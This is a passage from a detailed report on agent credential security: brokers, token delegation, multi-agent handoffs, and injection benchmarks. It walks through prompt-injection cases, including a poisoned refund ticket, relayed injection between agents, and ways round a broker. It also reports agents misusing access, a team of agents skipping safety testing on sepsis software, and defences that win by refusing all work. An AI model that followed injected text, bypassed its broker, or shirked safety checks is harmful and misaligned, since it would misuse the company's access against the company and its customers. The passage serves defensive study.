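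Anthropic considered giving the agent narrowly scoped tokens, but objected that this assumes limits on what a model can do with such a token, and models keep becoming more capable. So it moved the harness out of the container and used two patterns to keep the tokens out of reach of code in the sandbox.

The first bundles access with a resource. Anthropic's software uses a code repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox at the start and sets up the connection for later uploads and downloads, so the agent can use ordinary Git commands without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly where the token is stored afterwards. A common Git setup keeps it in a settings file next to the code, where any program in the sandbox could read it, so a company that copies this pattern should check where its own token is stored.

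For other tools, Anthropic keeps OAuth tokens in a vault. The model calls a tool through a dedicated proxy, which receives a token tied to the session, looks up the matching credentials and calls the outside service. Even the harness never receives the real credentials, so a flaw in the harness wouldn't directly expose them.

Moving the harness cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60%, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might not need. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the delay the credential proxy adds.

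Docker's sandboxes use a similar proxy on the user's computer. *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy matches each outgoing request to a declared service, then writes the real credential into the request's header, the part that carries login details. Code in the sandbox receives only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". Docker normally keeps the real value in the operating system's password store, but on a Linux machine without one, it uses a file protected by file permissions.

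Docker documents several gaps in this isolation:

- The author of a kit, a package that sets up an agent, can choose an option that sends real OAuth tokens into the sandbox.
- A service may repeat a secret in its reply, for example in an error message. For secrets that users define themselves, the proxy masks copies it recognises, but Docker warns that this can't guarantee secrecy.
- A user can have the proxy fetch secrets by running a helper program on the host. Docker advises keeping that program out of any folder the sandbox can write to. If the agent could edit the helper, its changes would run outside the sandbox, with access to the secrets.

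The two products also differ in what the user has to trust. A Managed Agents customer trusts Anthropic to run the vault. A Docker user keeps the vault on their own computer, where malware outside the sandbox may be able to read it.

### Three models in one draft

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) is the most detailed public design among these, but it has no official standing. Hartman submitted it in March as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted. The March version was still current in late August and was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so it has lapsed unless Hartman has posted a newer one. In July, Sweeney (2026) submitted another individual draft on the same problem, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System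 Environments*, which runs until January 2027.

Hartman compares three models. In the proxy model, the broker adds the real credential to each request, as in the example above. In the short-lived token model, the broker uses the real credential to obtain a temporary, narrowly scoped token, which the agent uses to call the service directly. In the wrapped key model, the broker gives the agent the real long-lived key and schedules its cancellation for when the task ends or its time runs out.

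| | Proxy | Short-lived token | Wrapped key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No real credential | A temporary credential | The real key |
| Extra delay | A second network hop on every call | One request for each token | None |
| If the broker fails | Every call stops | Calls stop when the current token expires | Calls continue, but the key may stay valid |
| Which services it works with | Any, if the proxy understands their requests | Those that can issue short-lived tokens | Any |

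Hartman recommends the short-lived token wherever a service supports it and discourages the wrapped key. So an agent under the recommended model does hold a credential, though not the valuable one. A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is 30 seconds for the 60-second token in Hartman's sample request and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Software can do a lot of damage in 30 seconds, but a thief can't save the token for later or sell it.

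Short-lived tokens make the broker a single point of failure, although Hartman's comparison lists only the proxy as one. The broker's tokens can't be renewed, so an agent has to request a new one each time one expires. With 60-second tokens, a broker outage would stop the agent within a minute. Longer-lived tokens would carry the agent through a short outage but would also be more useful to a thief.

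For the example company, the proxy's finer control over refunds matters more than the delay it adds. A token can be only as narrow as the service allows. If the billing service offers a single "issue refunds" permission, no token can limit the agent to one customer and $50. A proxy handles every request, so it can check the customer and the amount and refuse any refund outside those limits. The company could reasonably use short-lived tokens for reading tickets and a proxy for refunds.

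### Separating the decision from the keys

Hartman divides the broker in two. The policy decision point receives a signed request and decides whether to allow it, but has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point fetches secrets and issues tokens. It makes no policy decisions and acts only on signed approvals from the policy decision point. To ask for access, an agent submits its identity, the service and action it wants, the resource, and how long it needs access.

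An attacker who takes over the decision part gets no stored keys, but could approve requests from an agent they also control, and the delivery part would issue tokens for those requests. The split therefore protects the long-lived keys better than it protects the services those keys open. It gives less protection against an attacker who takes over the delivery part, because one who reads a real key there no longer needs anyone's approval.

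Requests fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Typical request | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low risk, authorised in advance and normal for this agent | Immediate, in under 10 milliseconds |
| Human | Moderate risk or unusual | A person answers a notification, and the broker refuses after five minutes by default |
| Strong authentication | High risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves it and confirms their identity with a security key or similar device |

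Hartman wants requests to go to somebody who understands the agent's work, such as the finance team for billing requests. A five-minute limit would be too short for the $120 refund in the running example. If the harness saved the run, the billing team could approve the refund the next morning, but the broker would already have refused the credential. The company would need a longer limit, or the agent would have to request the credential again after the approval.

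Short-lived tokens also increase the number of requests. An agent working steadily for an hour with 60-second tokens needs about 60 of them for each service. An automatic system can easily approve that many, but a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Human approval therefore works better for a single action, such as one refund, than for a period of access.

The agent also writes a short justification for each request. Hartman forbids the decision software to consider it, because a hijacked agent could write something persuasive, and concludes that no risk remains if developers follow the specification. But in the human tier, the approver sees the justification alongside the action and scope. A plausible false explanation could still persuade a busy person, a danger OWASP lists as human-agent trust exploitation. Facts from the invoice records would help the approver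 more than the agent's explanation for the payment.

### Binding a token to a key

A stolen token normally works from any computer until it expires. Hartman closes this gap with DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an existing internet specification that ties a token to a cryptographic key. It works as follows:

1. The agent creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public. A signature made with the private key can be checked with the public one.
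2. The agent gives the public key to the broker, which issues a token bound to it.
3. The agent signs each request with the private key.
4. The service accepts the request only if the token is valid and the signature matches the public key bound to it.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key, which never leaves the agent's side. A thief who copies both the token and the key can use the token. This is a realistic risk when both are in the same program's memory, so the agent's software should keep the private key where the model's code can't read it. If a service doesn't support DPoP, Hartman has the broker's proxy check the signature and then add the real credential.

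The draft is inconsistent about whether this protection is optional. Its security section requires bound tokens, but its feature list for a minimal deployment omits them and includes them only from the second level. A buyer whose supplier claims to follow the draft should ask whether tokens are bound.

### The draft's threat list

Hartman mentions ten threats in the summary but lists eleven in the appendix. The last column gives the risk Hartman expects to remain after the recommended safeguards are in place.

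| Threat | Severity | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over the broker | Critical | The real key is briefly in memory while the broker issues a token |
| A cancelled token still works | High | Some services remember earlier approvals for a time |
| Theft and reuse of a token | High | The thief copies the private key too |
| Approval bypass or fatigue | High | Technical controls can't fully solve human inattention |
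| Persuasive justifications | Medium | None, if developers follow the specification |
| Permissions combined across several agents | High | Monitoring needs time to learn what is normal |
| Tampering with the audit log | High | An attacker controls both the broker and the log |
| Malicious input to the policy software | Medium to high | Low, if developers build it correctly |
| Pressure to let requests through during a failure | High | It depends on how well the organisation is run |
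| Impersonation of an approver | High | Someone steals the approver's security key |
| Avoiding the broker | High | Machines with broad network access |

These ratings are one person's judgement, and the draft reports no tests of a working system. The entry on failures is stricter than the defaults in some of the products described earlier, because the broker issues nothing if the decision software, the vault or the audit log is unavailable. In an emergency, two people together can override the decision software, for 30 minutes by default, and the organisation must afterwards review what happened. Failing closed is easier for a broker than for a guard, because an agent without a credential has no access to begin with, but it means a fault in the log alone can stop every agent.

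No entry deals directly with a hijacked agent that asks for exactly what the policy allows. The entry on approval bypass comes closest, since it covers an agent that shapes its requests to qualify for automatic approval. Hartman recommends monitoring how agents use their tokens and acknowledges that misuse of even a short-lived token can cause significant damage.

### Theft of the secret and abuse of the access

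No broker can remove the risk that a hijacked agent will misuse a credential, as Docker's handling of SSH keys shows. Programmers use these keys for secure logins and code uploads. The private key stays on the host, and programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with it but can't read or copy it. A hijacked agent can request a signature too, and the service will accept a malicious upload signed that way like any other.

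The same would happen at the example company if text in a ticket led the assistant to forward a colleague's mail. The broker would receive a properly formed request from the right agent to a permitted service, so it would add the credential and the mail would go out. Brokering still helps the company a good deal by preventing theft of the secret, but it does not prevent abuse of the access.

| | A thief has the key | An attacker has hijacked the agent |
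|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can work | Any computer the service accepts | Only through the agent and the broker |
| For how long | Until somebody cancels the key | While hostile text can influence the agent |
| What the attacker can do | Everything the key allows | Only what the broker's rules allow |
| What the company can check | The service's own logs | The broker's record of each request as well |

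The right-hand column assumes a proxy. With short-lived tokens, the broker records only that it issued a token, so the company has to check the service's logs to see how the agent used it.

NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network, so a colleague could use that person's access just by asking, without stealing the credentials. NVIDIA describes missing access control as the most common failure it found. A broker would have hidden the credentials from the colleague but still applied them to the colleague's requests. The remedy is to check who is talking to the agent and limit each request to the requester's own permissions.

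A broker can also narrow access for each task. While the assistant handles a ticket, its credentials could cover only that customer's records, which would apply the rule on privileges that David C reported. The harness has to supply the record of the current task, because a hijacked agent could name a different one. In Hartman's design, the agent fills in the reference to the user's instruction, so a company would want to verify that reference.

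In Docker's sandboxes, a stored service credential is available to every sandbox unless the user restricts it to one. An agent that only handles tickets might therefore be able to use the company's code-hosting credential. The broker would keep the credential secret but still give the agent access it doesn't need.

Monitoring for unusual requests helps least against false refund claims. The billing agent issues refunds all day, so one more for $45 would not stand out.

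### What happened to LiteLLM?

A broker is an attractive target because it holds many secrets in one place. Hartman illustrates the danger with the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that sends requests to many AI providers and often holds keys for all of them, but the details of the attack support a slightly different lesson.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these searched the machine they ran on for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address the attackers controlled. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index where programmers get Python packages, traces the attack to a token exposed through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM had been using to check its own software.

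The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, and 46 minutes according to FutureSearch, which counted 46,996 downloads in that time. Automated systems may download a package many times, so this isn't a count of victims. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions, so a company could have installed a malicious version without choosing to use LiteLLM.

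Customers who ran LiteLLM's official gateway image were not affected, because it pinned the versions of its components. The attackers collected secrets that people had left on machines where the package was installed, rather than breaking into a central vault. A broker is meant to keep secrets off those machines, so the attack is better evidence against scattering secrets than against concentrating them.

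A broker also has software components that could be compromised. A malicious update to the component that handles keys would run where the real keys appear, and placeholders in the sandbox would not help. Hartman's safeguards are to erase each key from memory straight after use, give the delivery component no command line, and restrict its network connections. The official LiteLLM image suggests another safeguard, fixing the versions of a broker's components and reviewing updates before installing them.

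Whether concentration is worth the risk depends on how a company stored its secrets before. Suppose it has 50 laptops, each with a 1% chance of leaking its secrets in a year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

If every laptop holds the same shared keys, any one leak exposes them all, and a broker with a 1% chance of compromise is far safer. If each laptop holds different keys, the company expects to lose one laptop's keys about every two years, whereas a compromised broker could expose every key at once. These numbers are invented, but most companies that share a mail or billing key among several machines are closer to the shared-key case. Hartman also suggests that a company could buy brokering as a service, though then the supplier's security matters as much as the company's own.

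### Traffic that avoids the broker

A broker can't control access to a service that the agent can reach some other way. The example company's repository may still contain passwords that developers left there years ago. The assistant can read the repository, so it could find one and log in directly, and a hijacked assistant might do so on an attacker's instructions. The coding assistant in Udinmwen's report searched the machine's variables just because a file was missing. When a company moves its secrets into a vault, it therefore also has to find the old copies and cancel them.

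A proxy doesn't necessarily remove credentials that the agent supplies itself. Docker adds stored secrets only to encrypted web requests. If the network rules permit the destination, it forwards an unencrypted request without adding any secrets, but leaves in place any credential the program has already included.

Employees found ways round brokers for cloud services, and Hartman concludes from this that a company can't rely on the agent's cooperation. The agent should have no network path to the vault and no permission to read it. The network should also block direct connections to services that the broker handles.

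That last rule conflicts with Hartman's preferred model, in which the agent calls the service directly with its short-lived token, because blocking all direct traffic would stop those calls too. To allow them, the draft proposes a filter on outgoing traffic that lets a request through only if it carries a token from the broker. The company would then have to run this filter for every service, and would lose some of the simplicity that made short-lived tokens attractive.

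NVIDIA's tests suggest that network limits are worthwhile even when incomplete. When an agent could connect only to approved destinations, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They could still get secrets out through the chat, so the limits work best when the agent has no secrets.

Some traffic may still get past these measures, so Hartman also recommends comparing logs. A call that appears in the ticket service's log but has no match in the broker's log must have used a credential from somewhere else. The company can also plant a fake credential that no legitimate program should use, and treat any attempt to use it as an alarm. Both checks detect a bypass only after it has happened, but either could help the company find a forgotten password that its assistant, or someone else, has been using.

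## What can go wrong when one agent hands work to another?

An agent doesn't need a credential for a service if it can ask another agent that has one. The example company's assistant cannot issue refunds, but it can ask the billing agent, which can. Whether the refund is safe then depends on what the billing agent and the software around it can establish about the request.

### Handoffs and agents used as tools

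OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two ways of involving a specialist agent. In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation and answers the user directly. When the specialist is used as a tool, the first agent stays in charge, asks it for one piece of work and uses the result in its own reply. Docker's *Handoff Tool* makes the same distinction for its own agents. The company's billing agent works as a tool, because the assistant waits for its answer and then writes to the customer. Both are handoffs in the broad sense, because one agent passes another a task with some context and authority.

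In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the model starts a handoff by making a tool call, so injected text that can steer tool calls can also influence which agent takes over. The new agent receives the whole earlier conversation by default, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. A developer can filter this history, and one ready-made filter removes all tool calls.

If the billing agent receives the full history, it reads any hostile text in the ticket and any private mail the assistant opened earlier, but it can tell that the ticket arrived as a tool result. The filter removes the ticket but keeps whatever the assistant wrote about it, so the billing agent can receive a false claim without seeing where it came from.

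The defaults also change between versions. Version 0.6.0 of the toolkit began combining earlier turns into a single message labelled as the assistant's, and version 0.7.0 made this optional, according to *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, a copy of the release notes. After every upgrade, a company should check what its agents pass to each other.

OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent and add a specialist only when part of the work needs different instructions, tools or policy. Refunds are a good reason to add one, because the agent that reads every customer's tickets shouldn't also be able to pay out money.

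### What crosses the boundary

Four things should cross when the assistant passes a billing question on.

| What crosses | In the running example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Check for a double charge and refund it if there was one | The assistant asks for the refund and leaves out the check |
| The history | The ticket, earlier replies and tool results | Too much exposes private data, and too little hides the context |
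| The authority | Whose permission applies, for which customer and up to what amount | The billing agent uses its own broad permission |
| The record of origin | The customer made this claim, and no company record confirms it | The claim arrives as though a colleague had made it |

The record of who said what is the easiest part of a handoff to lose, because a summary can read well without it. Software can pass on a customer number or a token unchanged, but a model writes the summary and isn't required to include that record.

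The Agents SDK lets developers specify data that the model must supply when it starts a handoff, such as a reason for escalating a case. A required field for the source of each claim would help, but a misled model could fill it in wrongly. The harness fetched the ticket, so it can more reliably record where the text came from.

### A poisoned ticket

Suppose a customer opens a ticket that falsely claims a double charge and adds that a manager has already approved a $45 refund. The attack then proceeds like this:

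1. The assistant reads the ticket and summarises it for the billing agent. The summary states that the company charged the customer twice and that a manager has approved a refund.
2. The billing agent receives a clear request from the company's own assistant.
3. It issues the refund. The amount is below the $50 at which the billing team's rule calls for a person's approval.

The assistant has repeated a false statement without saying who made it, but it hasn't followed any hidden instruction. Several defences that could have helped now lack the information they need.

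| Fact lost in the summary | Defence that stops working |
|---|---|
| The text came from outside the company | Labels like those in CaMeL and PACT, which would have marked the claim as untrusted |
| The customer, not a manager, reported the approval | Any rule that treats approved refunds more leniently |
| The exact wording of the ticket | A guard that looks for signs of injection, because it now inspects the assistant's ordinary prose |
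| What the employee asked for | A judge that compares each action with the user's request |
| Which employee and customer the task concerned | Policies and credentials limited to that employee's rights or that customer's records |

Training a model to rank instructions by origin is also less useful after a handoff. If the harness presents the assistant's summary to the billing agent as a user's request, the customer's claim moves from the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

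Checking the invoice records would still stop this attack. A claim that no record can confirm, such as a promise made by phone, is harder to handle. Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the customer, and to do that they need to know that the customer is the claim's only source.

### Attacks that pass through other agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested such attacks on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator divided the work among five specialists and collected their results. The specialists retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The attacker did not control any agent but could place text in something that at least one agent would read. The researchers wrote 50 malicious texts for each of 14 types of attack and counted a success when an agent acted outside its permitted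 scope.

The most direct threat is relayed injection, in which one agent's output carries hostile instructions to the next. It succeeded in 36% of attempts. Paul and Nandy describe a compliance agent that reads a tool result containing an instruction to approve every request. The agent passes a tainted approval to the orchestrator, which trusts the compliance agent and forwards the approval without checking it again. They also cite a 2024 demonstration by Lee and Tiwari in which malicious prompts copied themselves from agent to agent, like a computer virus.

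An agent with few permissions can also use the access of an agent with more permissions by asking it to do something, which makes the second agent a confused deputy. In 26% of attempts, injected text got an agent to request work from agents outside the intended chain. In 32%, it got the orchestrator to send work to an unsuitable agent. For example, a task that needed compliance checks went to the code agent, which had no compliance rules.

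An attacker can impersonate another sender without stealing a password if agents judge messages by their appearance. Attacks in which one agent's output imitated the format of a system message succeeded 34% of the time.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Let P(a) be everything agent a can do with its own tools, and let b₁ to bₙ be the agents it can pass work to, directly or through others. The most that an attacker could achieve by hijacking a is then

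R(a) = P(a) ∪ P(b₁) ∪ … ∪ P(bₙ).

A team that reviews its agents one at a time checks only P(a), what each agent can do by itself. Suppose one agent can read staff mail but can't send anything, and another sends newsletters but can't open private files. Each looks safe alone, but if the mail reader can pass text to the newsletter agent, together they can leak the company's mail. A threat model should start from R(a), which includes what an agent can do through others. R(a) is an upper limit, because the other agents may refuse or their own controls may stop them.

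Some products don't separate permissions between agents. OpenAI's Multi-agent feature, which is in beta, lets a model create subagents to work in parallel. Every agent in the resulting tree has access to the same tools, and the tree has no fixed depth limit. Dividing work this way can make it faster and keep each agent's context focused, but it provides no security boundary. If the example company built its assistant on this feature and included the refund tool, a subagent assigned only to read tickets could issue refunds.

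### Four defences tested on six agents

Paul and Nandy tested four defences separately and together. The first column of figures gives success rates when the agents had only written instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

| Route of attack | Instructions only | Signed messages | Checks at each agent | Limited tools | Monitoring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
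| Tool results | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Limiting each agent's tools made no difference to attacks through messages between agents, perhaps because an agent without a tool can still ask another agent to use it. Paul and Nandy report that limiting tools stopped every attempt at privilege escalation in their tests, but that result covers only agents that tried to use forbidden tools themselves.

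The checks inspected every message entering or leaving an agent for signs of instructions, yet the success rate of attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%. Paul and Nandy do not explain why the checks had no effect there when they worked well on tool results.

They report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the figures in the last column, weighted by the number of attack types in each row, average 3.2%. The defences helped in this test either way, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

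The baseline rates are probably too high for current systems. Paul and Nandy ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are several generations old. For each type of attack, they reported the highest rate among the three models, which inflates the result even when the models are equally vulnerable. If each model had a true rate of 30%, the highest of the three measured rates would average about 35% by chance, given 50 independent attempts per model. They also revised texts that failed in early rounds, so the rates are for attacks they had already improved.

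The rates with defences may instead be too low, because the final set of texts was fixed. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an attacker who kept adapting to the defences might succeed more often. The study is more useful for comparing defences than for estimating risk.

The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds and involved 15 messages between agents. False alarms would be a bigger problem, because the classifier in the boundary checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless items. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages, 29% of workflows would have at least one false alarm.

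### What does a valid signature prove?

Signing the messages between agents cut the success rate of attacks between them from 31% to 2.8%, the largest effect of any single defence. Each message carried a cryptographic signature and a record of the agent that wrote it, the task, and earlier contributors. Receiving agents set aside unsigned messages. Paul and Nandy attribute the result to attackers being unable to forge a signature through injected instructions.

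That explains why a forged message would fail, but not why signing would stop relayed injection, where a genuine agent reads hostile text and writes a harmful message. The agent's software would sign that message like any other. The receiving agents may have used the record of earlier contributors, but Paul and Nandy don't describe how. A company that adds signatures should not expect the same improvement without finding out what produced it.

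*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can use existing internet standards to identify themselves. A signed proof attached to a message lets the receiver verify who sent it, that the sender holds the right private key, and that the proof belongs to that particular message. The billing agent could therefore verify that the refund request came from the company's assistant. The proof would not show whether there was a double charge, whether a manager approved anything, or whether a stranger's text had misled the assistant.

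Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which are short-lived and tied to the details of one transaction. An attacker who copied a token for a $45 refund could not use it for $450. But if the assistant took a false amount from the ticket at the start, the token would be tied to that amount.

Their rule on approvals is more useful against the poisoned ticket. When an agent asks a user to confirm a sensitive action, the user's answer doesn't count as authorisation until the authorisation server, which issues access tokens, has issued a verifiable grant. A claim that a manager approved a refund wouldn't be enough, whoever passed it on. The billing agent's software would look for the grant, which the customer can't create by writing a ticket.

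King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, point out that agents cannot always trust one another just because they share a trust domain, an area under common administrative control such as a company. They require each system to judge every interaction according to policy. They also require an intermediary that re-signs a message to preserve evidence of the original sender's signature, since otherwise the final receiver could identify only the last agent to handle it.

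King and colleagues want every request to carry its call chain, which includes the original user, each agent in between, and limits on scope, purpose and further delegation. The customer who wrote the ticket would not appear in this chain, because the customer delegated nothing. The minimum audit record that Kasselman and colleagues require covers the agent, the user, the resource, the action and the decision, but it also omits whoever wrote the text that led to the action. An investigator could follow the refund back to the employee and find only that the employee had asked the assistant to deal with a ticket.

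### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Tokens can show whose authority an agent is using. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another before calling another service. If the new token expresses impersonation, the service can't distinguish the program from the user. A token that expresses delegation names both, so the service can identify the program as acting for the user.

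A delegation token can also list earlier participants. At the example company, a token for the refund service could contain:

```
user:            the employee handling the ticket
current agent:   the billing agent
earlier agent:   the assistant
```

The refund service could then refuse requests that the employee had no right to make, even though the billing agent has broader access. But it could not apply a special rule to requests that came through the assistant, because the standard requires a service to base its access decision only on the main contents of the token and the current agent. Earlier agents are "informational only". King and colleagues want services to be able to refuse a request because of the chain of agents it passed through. A company that needs such rules has to go beyond the standard.

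Cancelling a token also may not cancel a new token that was issued in exchange for it. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two. If the employee cancels the assistant's token, the billing agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company's software passes the cancellation on.

### Delegation that narrows at each step

Sweeney's credential delegation draft addresses these weaknesses. A central delegation server issues every token, and agents use credentials only through that server, much as they would with a broker that acts as a proxy. Each token lists permitted operations, the resources they apply to, and constraints such as an expiry time or a maximum number of calls. If C₀ is what the user grants to the first agent, C₁ what that agent passes to the next, and so on, the server requires

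C₀ ⊃ C₁ ⊃ C₂ ⊃ …

Every agent must therefore receive strictly less authority than the one before it, and the server enforces this without relying on the agents. Suppose the employee lets the assistant read one customer's records and issue that customer one refund of up to $50. The assistant could give the billing agent only the right to refund a particular payment, up to $45. If the billing agent then followed a hidden instruction to refund a different customer, the server would reject the request.

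Under Sweeney's rule, an agent can pass on only the authority it has. The example company chose not to let its assistant issue refunds, so the assistant has no refund authority to give the billing agent. The company could grant the assistant a small refund allowance, but a hijacked assistant might be able to use it directly. It could instead give the billing agent its own standing authority, but then nothing in the assistant's request would limit that authority. Or the billing agent could ask the employee, since Sweeney's server can send a request to the user's device when an agent needs more authority than the existing rules allow. For small refunds, an allowance limited to one customer is probably the best of the three, because employees would soon tire of approval requests.

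Sweeney also wants to prevent an attack called chain splicing, disclosed on the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. Under the token exchange standard, a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can combine a user's token from one task with an agent's token from another. The authorisation server may then issue a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. In Sweeney's design, the server signs a receipt for each step that identifies the old token, the new token, both agents and the reduced permissions. Anyone checking the chain can follow these receipts back to the user's original consent, and tokens from unrelated tasks won't match.

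When a user cancels a token, the server must invalidate it within one second and every token derived from it within five seconds. It must also reject requests already in progress that use a cancelled token. This is much faster than waiting for expiry, since Sweeney recommends a token lifetime of 15 minutes and allows up to an hour. Cancellation doesn't reverse completed actions, so someone would still need to recover a refund paid in the first few seconds.

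Long chains make cancellation harder. Sweeney recommends a maximum depth of five. If every agent delegated to three others, five levels below the first agent would contain

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363

tokens, all of which the server would have to cancel within five seconds.

Like a broker, these measures don't stop a hijacked agent from using everything its token allows. The tokens also don't prove which model an agent is running, because the operator supplies the model's name. If the operator switches to a weaker model that is easier to inject, the token stays valid.

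No single approach has become standard. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on some part of agent identity or delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across token types. Two services could both support delegation and still interpret the chain differently. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has made the most formal progress. An IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, which is still some way from a finished standard.

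### Teams that fail without an attacker

Agents can also cause harm because none of them treats a problem as its own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A team had one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for part of the program.

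The instructions contained two goals that conflicted. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a perfect classifier had to treat 27 people to meet the safety goal. The average cost would then be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

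The agents had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs, and teams gave up more than single agents did. The table shows how far each team's average safety score fell below that of a single agent on the same model. It also includes a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
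| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so good results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, don't predict how a team will behave.

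On average across models, single agents scored 24.1 percentage points higher than teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software on real data or discover that it missed patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Once the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the gap fell to 3.9 points.

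This is good evidence but doesn't fully establish the cause. The language model that identified these behaviours in the transcripts was given each run's final result beforehand, which could have biased its judgements. It did have to support each judgement with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The researchers then tried several remedies. Group chat helped in some cases but was unreliable. Having agents review each other's work was also unreliable, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Appointing a safety lead, who was responsible for the finished product and allowed to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined this lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made individual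 agents more cautious without making them test more. The combination brought most teams close to the single agent's score, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points below it on the news task.

In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. An independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent. The study tested only Claude models, so the remedies may work differently on others.

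At the example company, the assistant might leave the invoice check to the billing agent, which might treat it as already done. An honest customer who misread a bank statement could then receive a refund by mistake. Making one agent responsible for the check should help, but the safety lead in the study could change everyone's work, and an agent with that much power would be a valuable target for injection. The company could limit the lead to rejecting work, but reviewers with only that power didn't reliably close the gap. For refunds, building the invoice check into the refund tool would be safer, because the check would run whichever agent called the tool.

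## How do published evaluations test an agent's defences?

The example company would want evidence that an invoice check or any other defence works before relying on it. Most public evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers run an agent in an imitation workplace, plant an injection in something it will read, and check what the agent did.

### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, established a design that many later benchmarks follow. They built four imitation workplaces: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has four parts:

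- The state is the simulated data, such as a mailbox or an account balance. Some entries contain a blank where the software can insert an injection.
- User tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying the bill in a certain file.
- Injection tasks are the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.
- Checks are short programs, one for each task, that compare the state before and after the run.

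In one test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the test software plants the injection in something the agent has to read to pay it. When the agent stops, one program checks whether it paid the bill correctly, and another checks whether it sent money to the attacker. The test doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

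They paired every user task in a workplace with every attacker goal there. With 97 user tasks and 27 goals, this gave

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

test cases. The benchmark has since grown to over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It can also give the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to find out whether the agent could achieve the goal at all.

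### Three measures, and an agent that refuses everything

AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Usefulness without attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no injection.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

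An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, but it is useless. This doesn't show in a report that gives only the attack success rate. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice when they ran GPT-4o with various defences on their own, harder benchmark.

| Defence | Useful without attack | Useful under attack | Attack success |
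|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI (a detector) | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT (a plan that the agent can revise) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
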